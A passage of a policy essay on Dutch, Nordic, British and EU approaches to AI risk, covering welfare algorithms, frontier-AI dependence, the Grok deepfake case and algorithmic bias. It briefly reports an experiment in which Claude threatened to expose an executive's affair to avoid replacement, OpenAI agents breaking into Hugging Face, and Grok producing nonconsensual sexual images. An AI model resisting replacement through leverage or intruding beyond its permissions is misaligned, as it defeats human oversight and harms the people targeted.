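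The state used SyRI in poorer districts of cities such as Rotterdam, Haarlem and Eindhoven. Tens of thousands of people live there, though there seems to be no official count of how many the software screened. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not exposed any fraudsters. Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected mainly that the system was too opaque for anyone to check. The government did not appeal.

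All this is good evidence for the continental half of the claimed split. The victims were individuals, the harms were discrimination and intrusion, and the remedies were compensation, a court ruling and more openness. The Dutch state now keeps a public register of its algorithms, which ministers show to other countries as an example. (Britain has had algorithm scandals too, so the Dutch are less unusual here than their fame suggests.)

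### "Alignment" in parliament

Some Dutch politicians used the vocabulary of AI safety early. On 28 March 2023, the day before the British government published its white paper, the liberal MP Dekker-Abdulaziz asked ministers to see how they could encourage research on AI safety, for example through the national research council. The motion also used the term "AI alignment" (Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023, *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*).

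In AI safety research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and people who fear loss of control fear a failure of alignment above all. Dekker-Abdulaziz used the term more broadly to mean developing AI in line with "our norms and values", an idea she took from a warning by the government's scientific council. In that sense, a benefits model that penalises foreigners is badly aligned whether or not anybody can switch it off. The harm described in the motion is AI that conflicts with society's values, and the text contains nothing about weapons or extinction.

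It is unclear whether the motion passed. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023), the lower house's record of votes on AI a week later, covers three other motions from the same day. Two of those passed with only one small group against. One asked ministers to talk to organisations about reducing AI's risks to society, and the other asked for a single vision of new AI products.

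MPs then mostly left the subject alone. Laurens Dassen, who leads the pro-European party Volt, had parliamentary motions counted for his 2026 policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*. About 25 a year were on AI, just over half a per cent of the total. MPs proposed 916 on asylum in the same period. Forty of the AI motions were mainly about opportunities, such as more AI in schools and hospitals. Another 29 expressed some concern, but only eight of those asked for regulation. Dassen was campaigning for more attention to AI, so he had a reason to stress how little there was, but the figures come from parliament's own information service. They suggest that Dutch MPs gave little attention to either catastrophe or rights.

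### What the security services feared

In December 2024, the two Dutch intelligence services and the national counter-terrorism coordinator published a joint analysis that considered whether AI might escape human control. *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (Nicolaï, 2026), a set of questions from a senator for the Party for the Animals, recounts their conclusion that AI gaining control over people was "for now" no threat to national security. The three bodies called the chance of it very slight, and expected the danger over the next few years to come from people who deliberately misuse AI.

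A report for one of those services took the same approach a year later. Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues (2025), in *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI*, wrote for the domestic intelligence service and the regulator for digital infrastructure. They work at Clingendael, a think tank on international affairs in The Hague. From interviews and a workshop with experts they built three scenarios for the next three to five years:

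- *Powerful open models spread to everyone.* A swarm of drones, steered by AI around the jamming, blows up five container ships in the port of Rotterdam, and the police can't work out who sent it. Faked videos swamp an election.
- *AI agents are everywhere.* States and their technology companies compete fiercely, office workers lose their jobs, and hospitals depend on automated decisions that can fail or discriminate.
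- *Only America and China have advanced AI.* The American president threatens to cut Europe off unless it gives up Chinese technology and most of its ethical rules for AI. The EU gives in.

The harms in the study's scenarios are terrorism, disinformation, social upheaval and dependence. Gomes and colleagues excluded artificial general intelligence, which they define loosely as AI at least as intelligent and adaptable as humans across most tasks. They did this to limit the study's scope, without concluding that such AI won't arrive, and they noted the heated debate about it. They also warned that more widely available models could help people misuse biotechnology, and that agents make AI less predictable. Still, one of their ten starting points was that the real risk is "not AI itself" but how governments, companies and citizens build it into society. An official at Britain's AISI would probably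 have wanted at least one scenario in which the AI itself was the problem.

(They also expected the EU's computing threshold for systemic-risk models to become useless within a short time.)

### Losing access to frontier AI

Part of Clingendael's dependence scenario came true within seven months, in June 2026, when the American ban on foreign users led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Dutch ministers had been preparing for that kind of problem. In a letter to parliament of 12 December 2025, they promised to reduce risky dependence on foreign suppliers and resist the concentration of power in a few technology companies (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken*, 2025). The letter describes AI mainly as the object of a power struggle between the United States and China, and mentions general intelligence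 once, as something each country wants to reach first.

The ministers also wrote at length about rights. They wanted as many countries as possible to join the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, and said the Netherlands was among the first to try the assessment method that goes with it. They mentioned frontier risk mostly in passing. They repeated the security services' finding that AI would probably strengthen nearly every existing threat to the country, and noted that a Dutch scholar, Haroon Sheikh, sits on the expert panel for the international safety report that came out of the Bletchley summit. They named Britain as a possible partner, but for building AI that could replace American systems.

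Four days after the shutdown, two MPs asked for a stronger response. Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, wrote that the availability of a strategic technology must not depend on the unilateral decisions of other countries. They wanted the government to lead, with European partners, in creating the conditions for leading frontier models, including computing power, research and talent. Their concern was the harm of lacking frontier AI, whereas governments at Bletchley had discussed the risks of frontier AI itself.

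On 31 August, Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, answered 23 further questions from MPs in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026). She confirmed that the cabinet had received no warning and that Europe had no model of comparable quality. She thought the direct damage to Dutch business was limited, because the restrictions had ended and other good models remained available, but that a similar decision in future could hurt more. She also said that such models let attackers find and exploit software weaknesses much faster and let defenders repair them faster too, and that organisations that still defend themselves by hand would fall behind.

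She had told the European Commission that the Netherlands was interested, with reservations, in a Franco-German project to build frontier models. But she would not reopen the decision against spending public money on one of the EU's gigafactories, which she thought the market should finance. She also declined for diplomatic reasons to publish the government's analyses of its dependence, but offered to brief parliament in confidence.

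MPs also asked whether the Netherlands should have its own AI safety institute. They argued that the country had no independent way to test the models its economy relied on, whereas AISI in London could test models through agreements with the laboratories. Aerdts replied that officials were studying an institute on the British model and expected to finish in September. Britain had created its institute out of fear of sudden advances in AI, but the idea appealed to Dutch MPs partly because it would make them less dependent on American companies' claims about their own products.

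### The strategy of July 2026

The Dutch government published its international AI strategy on 3 July. In a covering letter, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2026), ministers referred to recent developments in advanced models and to an increasingly intense public debate, citing a papal encyclical on AI from May as an example of the debate.

The Dutch government's English summary of its AI strategy leaves out its concerns about AI systems themselves. It lists only dependence on a few non-European providers, attacks on digital infrastructure, and disinformation. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* (2026), the full text, which several ministries wrote, also lists systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, changes in warfare, the energy that data centres use, and the erosion of human autonomy. It cites the 2026 edition of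 Bengio's international safety report, but does not mention extinction, or loss of control under that name.

Their three aims show their order of priorities: a more competitive AI industry, less dependence on others, and responsible and safe use. Under the third aim, they want other countries to adopt the AI Act, the Council of Europe treaty and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as reference points for an approach in which safety and human rights go "hand in hand".

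Three of the plans would suit a government that did fear catastrophe. The Netherlands would seek to join the international testing network that Britain chairs, look into founding a safety institute, and explore "compute governance" with like-minded countries, which means supervising the chips and data centres that powerful AI needs. The Dutch could have more influence over compute governance than their country's size suggests, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But the strategy gives the purpose of compute governance as limiting misuse and escalation, and commits the government only to exploring the idea.

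### Extinction as a subject for MPs

Dutch campaigners had been talking about extinction for years. Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory, a small non-profit in Amsterdam, in 2021. It works mainly through press articles and public debates, where MPs have appeared with researchers such as Stuart Russell. It has also proposed a conditional treaty, under which governments would agree in advance to stop training more capable models once public testing institutes judged that loss of control was near. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a halt without waiting for such a judgement. It is hard to show that either group changed a government decision, but official Dutch calm about AI was not due to a lack of warnings.

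Dassen's paper brought much of their case into parliament. It opens with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, working in a simulated company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Dassen calls this loss of control and asks what would happen if such a system ran the electricity grid. He then covers biological weapons, racism and sexism in training data, the concentration of power in a few companies, deepfakes, and dependence on America. He wants a treaty modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and a mechanism inside AI chips to verify that countries comply. He also wants to tax companies that replace workers with AI, and to allow only European AI in critical government services.

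The list shows that a politician can fear both AI that resists shutdown and AI that discriminates, without treating one fear as a distraction from the other, though a sceptic could object that a list this long has no priorities. Dassen's fears of catastrophe and of dependence are harder to reconcile. He wanted a treaty to restrain the most dangerous AI, but in the same summer he co-signed a motion for Europe to develop leading frontier models.

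The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents led other parties to raise the subject. On 10 September 2026 Chris Stoffer, who leads a small conservative Protestant party, submitted questions about press reports in which an Anthropic employee said that AI might wipe out humanity. The state secretary replied for herself and the justice minister on 26 October (Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*). In the Senate, Nicolaï asked whether national-security law could deal with the danger of a private company's AI acting on its own, with no hostile person or state behind it. He also asked whether the "for now" of December 2024 still held after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It was a good question, because the security services had been calm only because they assumed that any misuse of AI would be by a person.

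Prime Minister Rob Jetten moved in the same direction on 17 September, the day after von der Leyen's speech, when he supported a Dutch safety institute like those in other European countries (Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026)). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reports that he wanted a group of European countries to move faster on international rules, and that the Netherlands planned talks on stricter safeguards at the UN the following week. The Netherlands then signed the Paris Call.

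None of this has produced an institute yet. The research organisation TNO (2026) has studied safety scenarios, the rise of institutes abroad and existing Dutch initiatives. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that by early November officials had postponed their own advice from September to December. It also describes the cabinet's new 28-page vision of AI, in which the only funding figure is €120 million for Dutch participation in an EU-wide AI project. Dassen called the vision "a toothless tiger". The €120 million is close to the £100 million that Britain gave its institute in 2023, but it is for taking part in AI development, while the British money went mainly to testing.

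### Swedish thinkers and the Swedish government

Several of the people who made AI catastrophe a respectable subject come from Sweden. Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* usually counts as a British contribution, was born in Helsingborg. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grew up in Stockholm and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter of March 2023. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, signed that letter. He had already written about the dangers of superintelligence in *Here Be Dragons* (2016), and he has argued about them in the Swedish press ever since.

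Their careers say something about the claimed split. Bostrom and Tegmark became famous abroad, where universities and donors were willing to pay for research on existential risk. Anders Sandberg, another Swede, spent many years at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm after Oxford closed it in 2024. Some of the "British" fear of AI was therefore Swedish in origin, and Britain's contribution was to give it an institution. (The Cambridge centre CSER has a similar history, since one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, is Estonian.)

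The Swedish government has shown much less interest in frontier risk. Its 2018 national approach to AI is mostly about education, research, innovation and infrastructure, though it also covers ethics and trust. In November 2024 a government commission under Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former head of Ericsson, published a roadmap with 75 proposals costing about 12.5 billion kronor over five years. The commission was mainly worried that Sweden was falling behind comparable countries. In June 2025 the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the EU's AI rules confusing and asked for a pause in applying them.

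Swedish ministers haven't pushed especially hard for rights either, though Sweden has had its own problem with welfare algorithms. In 2024 journalists at *Svenska Dagbladet* and Lighthouse Reports found that a system for detecting fraud in parental benefits flagged women and people with a foreign background more often than others. The social insurance agency later stopped using it. Sweden is on neither published list of countries that signed the Paris Call. Swedes who want to work on frontier risk can do so at a university or a think tank, but the government has few such jobs.

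### Denmark, Norway and Finland

Denmark fits the continental stereotype best. Its 2019 AI strategy begins with a shared ethical basis that puts people at the centre, and sets out principles such as dignity, equality and self-determination. In 2025 the government proposed giving people the right to control the use of their face and voice, as a defence against deepfakes. In November 2024 Amnesty International reported that the Danish benefits agency used up to 60 algorithmic models to look for fraud, and that some of them could discriminate against migrants and people in unusual living arrangements.

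Denmark's best-known parliamentary moment on AI came on 31 May 2023, when Mette Frederiksen, then prime minister, told the Folketing that ChatGPT had written part of the speech she was giving. She called the technology fascinating and frightening. Official Danish interest in frontier risk seems slight, since the country did not go on to set up a testing institute and is not on the lists of Paris Call signatories.

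Norway is outside the EU, though it applies many of the EU's rules. Its 2020 AI strategy combines innovation with human rights and privacy. In 2023 the government promised a billion kroner over five years for research on AI, including its consequences for society. The Norwegian Consumer Council, a state-funded body, was probably the strongest official voice on AI's harms that year. Its report *Ghost in the Machine* covers manipulation, bias, privacy, fraud and the treatment of workers who label training data. Langsikt, an Oslo think tank that works on long-term policy, is the nearest Norwegian counterpart to the groups in Paris that pressed Macron.

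Finland published one of Europe's earliest national AI strategies in 2017. The strategy aimed for Finland to lead in applying AI, and a free online course, *Elements of AI*, later taught the basics to more than one per cent of the population. In an early discrimination case in 2018, a Finnish tribunal ruled against a credit company that had refused a man a loan based on statistics about his sex, age, first language and home district, without looking at his own income or payment record.

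The Finnish parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, which gave it a forum for discussing distant dangers. The committee questioned a language model as a witness in 2021, before most politicians had heard of one, but it treated AI mainly as a force for change in work and society. The Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala co-wrote a survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from general AI in 2015, but it did not lead to a state programme.

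None of the four Nordic countries was a founding member of the international testing network. Sweden, Denmark and Finland were represented there only through the EU's AI Office, and Norway was not represented at all. Finland and Norway have since signed the Paris Call. Signing requires little of a country with no frontier laboratory, because most of the duties fall on others. Even so, the text both governments signed mentions loss of control and not human rights, which would have surprised anyone who knew only their earlier strategies.

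### Dependence before catastrophe

The Dutch government worries about both foreign dependence and catastrophe, but dependence came first and remains the greater concern. It was central to the letter of December 2025 and the strategy of July 2026. The prime minister took up loss of control only in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. Nordic officials have usually worried instead about falling behind in the use of AI, though they are also concerned about rights, especially in Denmark. Finland and Norway have now acknowledged catastrophic risk, while Sweden and Denmark have shown little official sign of doing so.

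The fear of being cut off from frontier AI and the fear of losing control of it are partly about the same weakness. A country that can't build frontier models, and can't examine them without a company's permission, depends on others both for access and for assurance that the models are safe. A testing institute would help a little with both problems. But the two fears can lead to conflicting policies, because a government afraid of being cut off wants more frontier AI in Europe soon, while one afraid of losing control may want everybody to slow down.

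The claimed split between concern about catastrophe and concern about rights leaves out dependence. This is a serious omission, because Dutch ministers gave dependence more attention than any other danger. The Dutch record also supports the view that institutions matter more than nationality. Until 2026 the Netherlands had data-protection officials, human-rights lawyers and intelligence services working on AI, and each found the kinds of harm it was set up to look for, but nobody in the government had the job of testing whether a frontier model would obey its operators.

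## Online safety in Britain and the Grok deepfake case

The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, the same day Sunak told the Royal Society that humanity might lose control of AI. The Act has had more effect on technology companies in Britain than the speech has. It covers harms such as child abuse images, fraud and threats, and it lets a regulator impose fines, which no British measure on frontier AI does.

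The policy has also outlasted several governments. Theresa May's government published the plan in April 2019, Sunak's got it through Parliament, and Keir Starmer's brought the main duties into force. It isn't an AI law, though. Officials drafted most of it before ChatGPT was released, and the gaps became obvious in January 2026, after users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs to make people appear undressed.

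### What the Act requires

Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, enforces the Act, which applies to companies anywhere in the world if enough of their users are in Britain. It covers three kinds of service:

- *User-to-user services*, where people can see what other users post. Social networks, forums and messaging apps all count.
- *Search services*, which look through many websites or databases.
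- *Services that publish pornography*, even if their users can't post anything.

The duties on illegal content have applied to the first two kinds since March 2025. A company must assess the risk that people will meet illegal material on its service, then take proportionate steps to prevent it. The strictest duties are for "priority" content, which includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The company must also take illegal material down quickly once it knows about it, and assess the risks again before making any significant change to the service.

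Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have also had to protect them from material that is legal for adults, such as pornography or posts that encourage self-harm. For pornography, services must use "highly effective" age checks. A face scan that estimates age can qualify, but asking users to tick a box saying they are over 18 can't.

Ofcom judges a company's systems rather than individual posts. One illegal picture on a network doesn't prove a breach, but a network that never considered where such pictures might come from has probably broken the law. When it opened its case against X, Ofcom (2026) stressed that it is "not a censor" and doesn't tell platforms which posts to remove.

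### Ofcom's powers and their limits

Ofcom can demand information from a company and fine it for answering late or inaccurately. If the evidence points to a breach, Ofcom issues a provisional decision and hears the company's reply before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to drop a site, or internet providers to block it.

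By January 2026, less than a year after the first duties began, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. One was against a "nudification" site, which uses AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, but it was for lacking age checks. The largest fine so far was £1 million, against a pornography company. In September Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information.

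These are small sums beside the legal maximum, and Ofcom can't always collect them. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that it is hard to recover money from foreign sites with no British assets (Griffiths, 2026). He adds that Ofcom can't get a site blocked just because its owner hasn't paid. He also says that a court-led process isn't particularly fast, and suggests a new power to give companies urgent orders directly.

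### Chatbots outside the Act

In February 2026, Ofcom (2026) said that the Act doesn't regulate a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography. Much of what a regulated chatbot produces may also fall outside the Act. If a chatbot makes an image without searching the internet, the Act generally covers that image only if it is pornographic or users can share it with one another on the service.

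The same picture can therefore fall under different rules. If somebody asks Grok on X to undress a colleague in a photo and the result appears in a public reply, X has duties to prevent it and take it down. Those duties don't apply if the person uses the separate Grok app and keeps the picture private, and the most the Act could then require of xAI was a check that the user was an adult. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, though it was still considering a case over age checks.

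That month Starmer's government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to do this, but they had not used that power by October.

### Ofcom and the government respond to Grok

The images spread over Christmas 2025. Users replied to a woman's photograph on X, told Grok to put her in a bikini or less, and Grok posted the result publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from that period, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Just over half of the images it analysed showed people in minimal clothing, most of whom appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate,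 a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so it is only a rough guide.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied in time. It also limited Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers, a move that Starmer's office called insulting to victims. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks, kept illegal images away from British users, removed them promptly and protected children from pornography.

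X now faced a possible ban in Britain. Musk said the country wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*.

Sharing an intimate deepfake (a fabricated image that looks real) was already a crime. Parliament had also passed a law in June 2025 making it a crime to create or request one, but ministers did not bring that offence into force until 6 February 2026.

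By 15 January X had said that it had stopped the Grok account from making such images. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its case open. It is unclear how much the investigation contributed to the change. X acted within three days of the investigation opening, but it had many reasons to do so, including that Indonesia and Malaysia had just blocked Grok altogether.

In February, Ofcom announced an audit to test X's claims, in which its researchers would try out X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Reuters also tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

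The investigation narrowed in October. Ofcom's public case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), records that some accounts without age checks could still reach pornography on X, for reasons unrelated to Grok. X fixed the fault. Ofcom stopped investigating the duties on children without ruling on them, but continued to investigate the duties on illegal content and complaints. Nine months into the investigation, it had not issued a provisional decision or a fine.

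### The data protection case

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened its own investigation into xAI as well as X on 3 February. The regulator is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether Grok had adequate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, so she has rights over what a company does with it, even if the result never appears on a social network.

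The ICO can therefore investigate the development of Grok itself, which Ofcom could not do. It enforces the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Ireland's regulator opened a similar inquiry into X two weeks later under the EU regulation. The British law that went furthest in covering the AI system itself therefore protects rights that Britain shares with the continent.

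### The European Commission's case

The Commission told X on 8 January to keep all its documents on Grok, and opened a formal investigation on 26 January, two weeks after Ofcom opened its own. The Commission couldn't easily use the AI Act. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission had no direct means of acting against Grok itself at that stage and that critics had accused it of doing nothing.

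The European Commission turned to the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the largest platforms must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. The term is much broader here than in the AI Act and does not depend on computing power. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X had been deploying Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to posts.

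The Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's wellbeing. It is also investigating whether X sent it a special risk report before introducing Grok's features, as the DSA requires when a new feature has a critical effect on a platform's risks (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Ofcom is asking nearly the same question about X under the British duty to reassess risk before a significant change.

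| Body | Opened in 2026 | Law | Target | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Online Safety Act | X | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act | X | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| ICO | 3 February | UK data protection law | X and xAI | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance with the DSA, argues that the failure was fairly plain. None of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that X had to include Grok in its reports because the chatbot is either part of X or closely enough related to it. Her article is an opinion piece and X may well contest her reading of the law, but a chatbot that posts pictures on a network seems clearly relevant to the network's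 risks.

In early December Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome. Such a wait is not unusual for the Commission, which opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because X's blue checkmarks could mislead users about which accounts were genuine. This is its only DSA fine against X so far, and it did not concern Grok. X offered remedies, which the EU accepted in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). But X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to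 defend its stand against X*, 2026). Vergnolle fears that American pressure could weaken the Grok case too.

### Two bans on nudification tools

British ministers announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, before the Grok scandal broke. In January they said the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law later in 2026, would make it a crime to supply tools designed to create intimate images without consent. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, describes doubt about whether this would cover a multi-purpose system like Grok. xAI could say it had designed Grok to answer questions and draw pictures of all kinds.

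The EU's ban came later but is broader. It wasn't in the amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Legislators added it after the Grok case, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. It is one of the Act's outright prohibitions, like the ban on social scoring. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) explains that it covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A second clause bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

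Suppose a company sells a general photo editor with no filters, and a customer uses it to undress a classmate. Under the EU's ban, the customer has broken the law, and the company probably has too. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers can't put such a system on the market without adequate technical safeguards, such as ways to detect abuse. Under the British plan, the company's guilt would depend on what it had designed the editor to do. The customer would also be guilty in Britain, under the offence of creating an intimate image.

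Breaking the EU's ban on AI nudification apps can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta how people find these apps through their services (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). National authorities and the AI Office will enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court themselves (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*).

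A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to call the ban a failure, but the EU's authorities are likely to have trouble fining small sites run from abroad, as Ofcom does.

### What else the EU changed in 2026

The EU law that banned nudification tools also delayed most of the AI Act's protection against discrimination. It is part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules for business. The European Parliament approved the law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

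The main duties for high-risk systems include checking training data for bias, keeping records and making sure a person can oversee the system. Companies were due to meet these duties from August 2026, but the omnibus delayed the start to December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline moved back one year, to August 2028. The technical standards that companies were meant to follow weren't ready, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, presents the delay as a way to avoid legal uncertainty.

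Two smaller changes also favoured companies. Machinery makers no longer face overlapping safety rules, and providers of generative systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-made content in machine-readable form.

The Commission's original proposal went further in places. It would have removed the duty to register a system in a public database when the provider decides that a system on the high-risk list isn't really high-risk. Campaigners objected that nobody outside the company would then know which systems to question. The proposal would also have let more developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. This gives up some privacy to get more equality, which is awkward for anyone who treats rights as a single cause.

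A woman in Lyon whose classmate makes a fake nude of her in January 2027 can rely on a new prohibition in the AI Act. If recruitment software rejects her the same month, most of the Act's safeguards won't apply for nearly another year. She can still use data protection and equality law, and the safeguards have been delayed, not repealed. But when EU legislators decided what was urgent in 2026, they chose sexual abuse and child protection, where Britain had also concentrated its effort. That vote doesn't fit very well with the idea that the EU steadily puts rights first.

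### The complaint against the Online Safety Act

Civil-liberties groups such as the Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch have long argued that Britain's Online Safety Act itself threatens rights. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it in the summer of 2025, after its age checks took effect.

One complaint about the Act is that it weakens privacy. Adults must now prove their age to see lawful pornography, often by showing a company their face or passport, and that data can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photographs from a contractor. The Act also lets Ofcom require services to scan for child abuse material, even in private messages. Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so the company would probably have to scan it on the user's phone before encryption.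 Signal threatened to leave Britain over this. In September 2023 ministers said that Ofcom would not use the power until scanning was technically feasible, but they kept it in the Act.

Critics who worry about free expression object mostly to the Act's incentives. A platform risks a large fine if it leaves illegal posts up but very little if it takes down lawful ones, so a cautious company will remove anything doubtful. The Act does require companies to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy. The critics think this duty is too weak to change those incentives, and they are probably right, because the penalties for leaving illegal posts up are much larger.

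This does little to support Musk's complaint about the Grok case. Nobody has a serious free-speech interest in sexual images of real children, or in generating images that undress a stranger without her consent. Ofcom was also more careful than its critics might expect. It called blocking a site a significant step that it was unlikely to take routinely, because of the effect on free expression.

The privacy complaint also arises in the EU. In 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring services to scan private messages for child abuse material, and the proposal drew much the same objections. The EU Kids Act that von der Leyen announced in 2026 can't keep children under 13 off social media without some kind of age check.

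### Protection and rights

The Grok case is strong evidence against the view that Britain is too preoccupied with catastrophe to deal with harm that AI is already doing. Ofcom opened its case before the Commission did, can fine companies a larger share of their revenue, and has several hundred people working on online safety. Nobody in the British response suggested focusing on superintelligence instead. The evidence is weaker on outcomes, since neither Ofcom nor the Commission had punished X over Grok by early December.

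Britain and the EU did describe the harm somewhat differently. Ofcom repeatedly said it wanted to protect people in Britain, especially children, from illegal content. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, asked whether X had treated the "rights of European citizens" as "collateral damage" (EU Reporter, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The wording matters less than it seems in this case. The DSA has a separate heading for risks to fundamental rights, but the risks that the Commission listed when it opened the case (illegal content, gender-based violence, harm to wellbeing) come under other headings. When Virkkunen welcomed the nudification ban in December, she said that it "strengthens the protection of women and children". Ofcom (2026) had used much the same terms in September, when it warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against intimate images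 and deepfakes.

The wording matters more when a victim seeks a remedy. A woman in the EU can now take the maker of a nudification tool to court under the AI Act. In Britain she can go to the police about the man who used it, or complain to X, but Ofcom doesn't rule on individual complaints. The Online Safety Act benefits her as one of many users a better-run platform would protect. Under the Act, free expression and privacy are mainly things a company should bear in mind while it protects people.

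This approach works fairly well for deepfakes, because almost everyone agrees that they do harm and Parliament has made them a crime. It does not help someone who is refused a loan by a model that nobody will explain to them, because they have seen no illegal content and may not know that they have been wronged.

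## Algorithmic bias and human rights in British AI policy

A British regulator dealt with a biased computer program long before ministers worried about frontier AI. In the early 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to sort applications. A member of staff had written it to match the human selectors' choices, and it did so closely, marking down women and people whose names didn't look European, as the selectors had. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, then the regulator for race discrimination, found that the school had broken the law. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin.

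Few people would call that program AI today, but it is a clear case of algorithmic bias, in which an automated system treats some groups systematically worse than others. Politicians returned to the problem as machine learning spread. A Commons committee raised it in 2016, and MPs devoted a whole report to decision-making algorithms in 2018. That year ministers also set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body, and asked it to review bias.

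Within two weeks in August 2020, more than three years before the Bletchley summit, the British state lost a court case over one automated system and abandoned two others.

### Police cameras in Cardiff

Britain's leading judgment on bias in a public body's software is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force had used live facial recognition about 50 times since May 2017 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people not suspected of anything.

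Facial recognition software measures each face that passes a camera, compares the measurements with photographs on a watchlist, and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score is above a set threshold, an officer gets an alert, looks at the two pictures and decides whether to act. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but causes more false alarms. If the software is worse at telling Black women apart than at telling white men apart, using the same threshold for both creates bias, because there will be more false alarms for Black women and the police will stop more of them for no reason.

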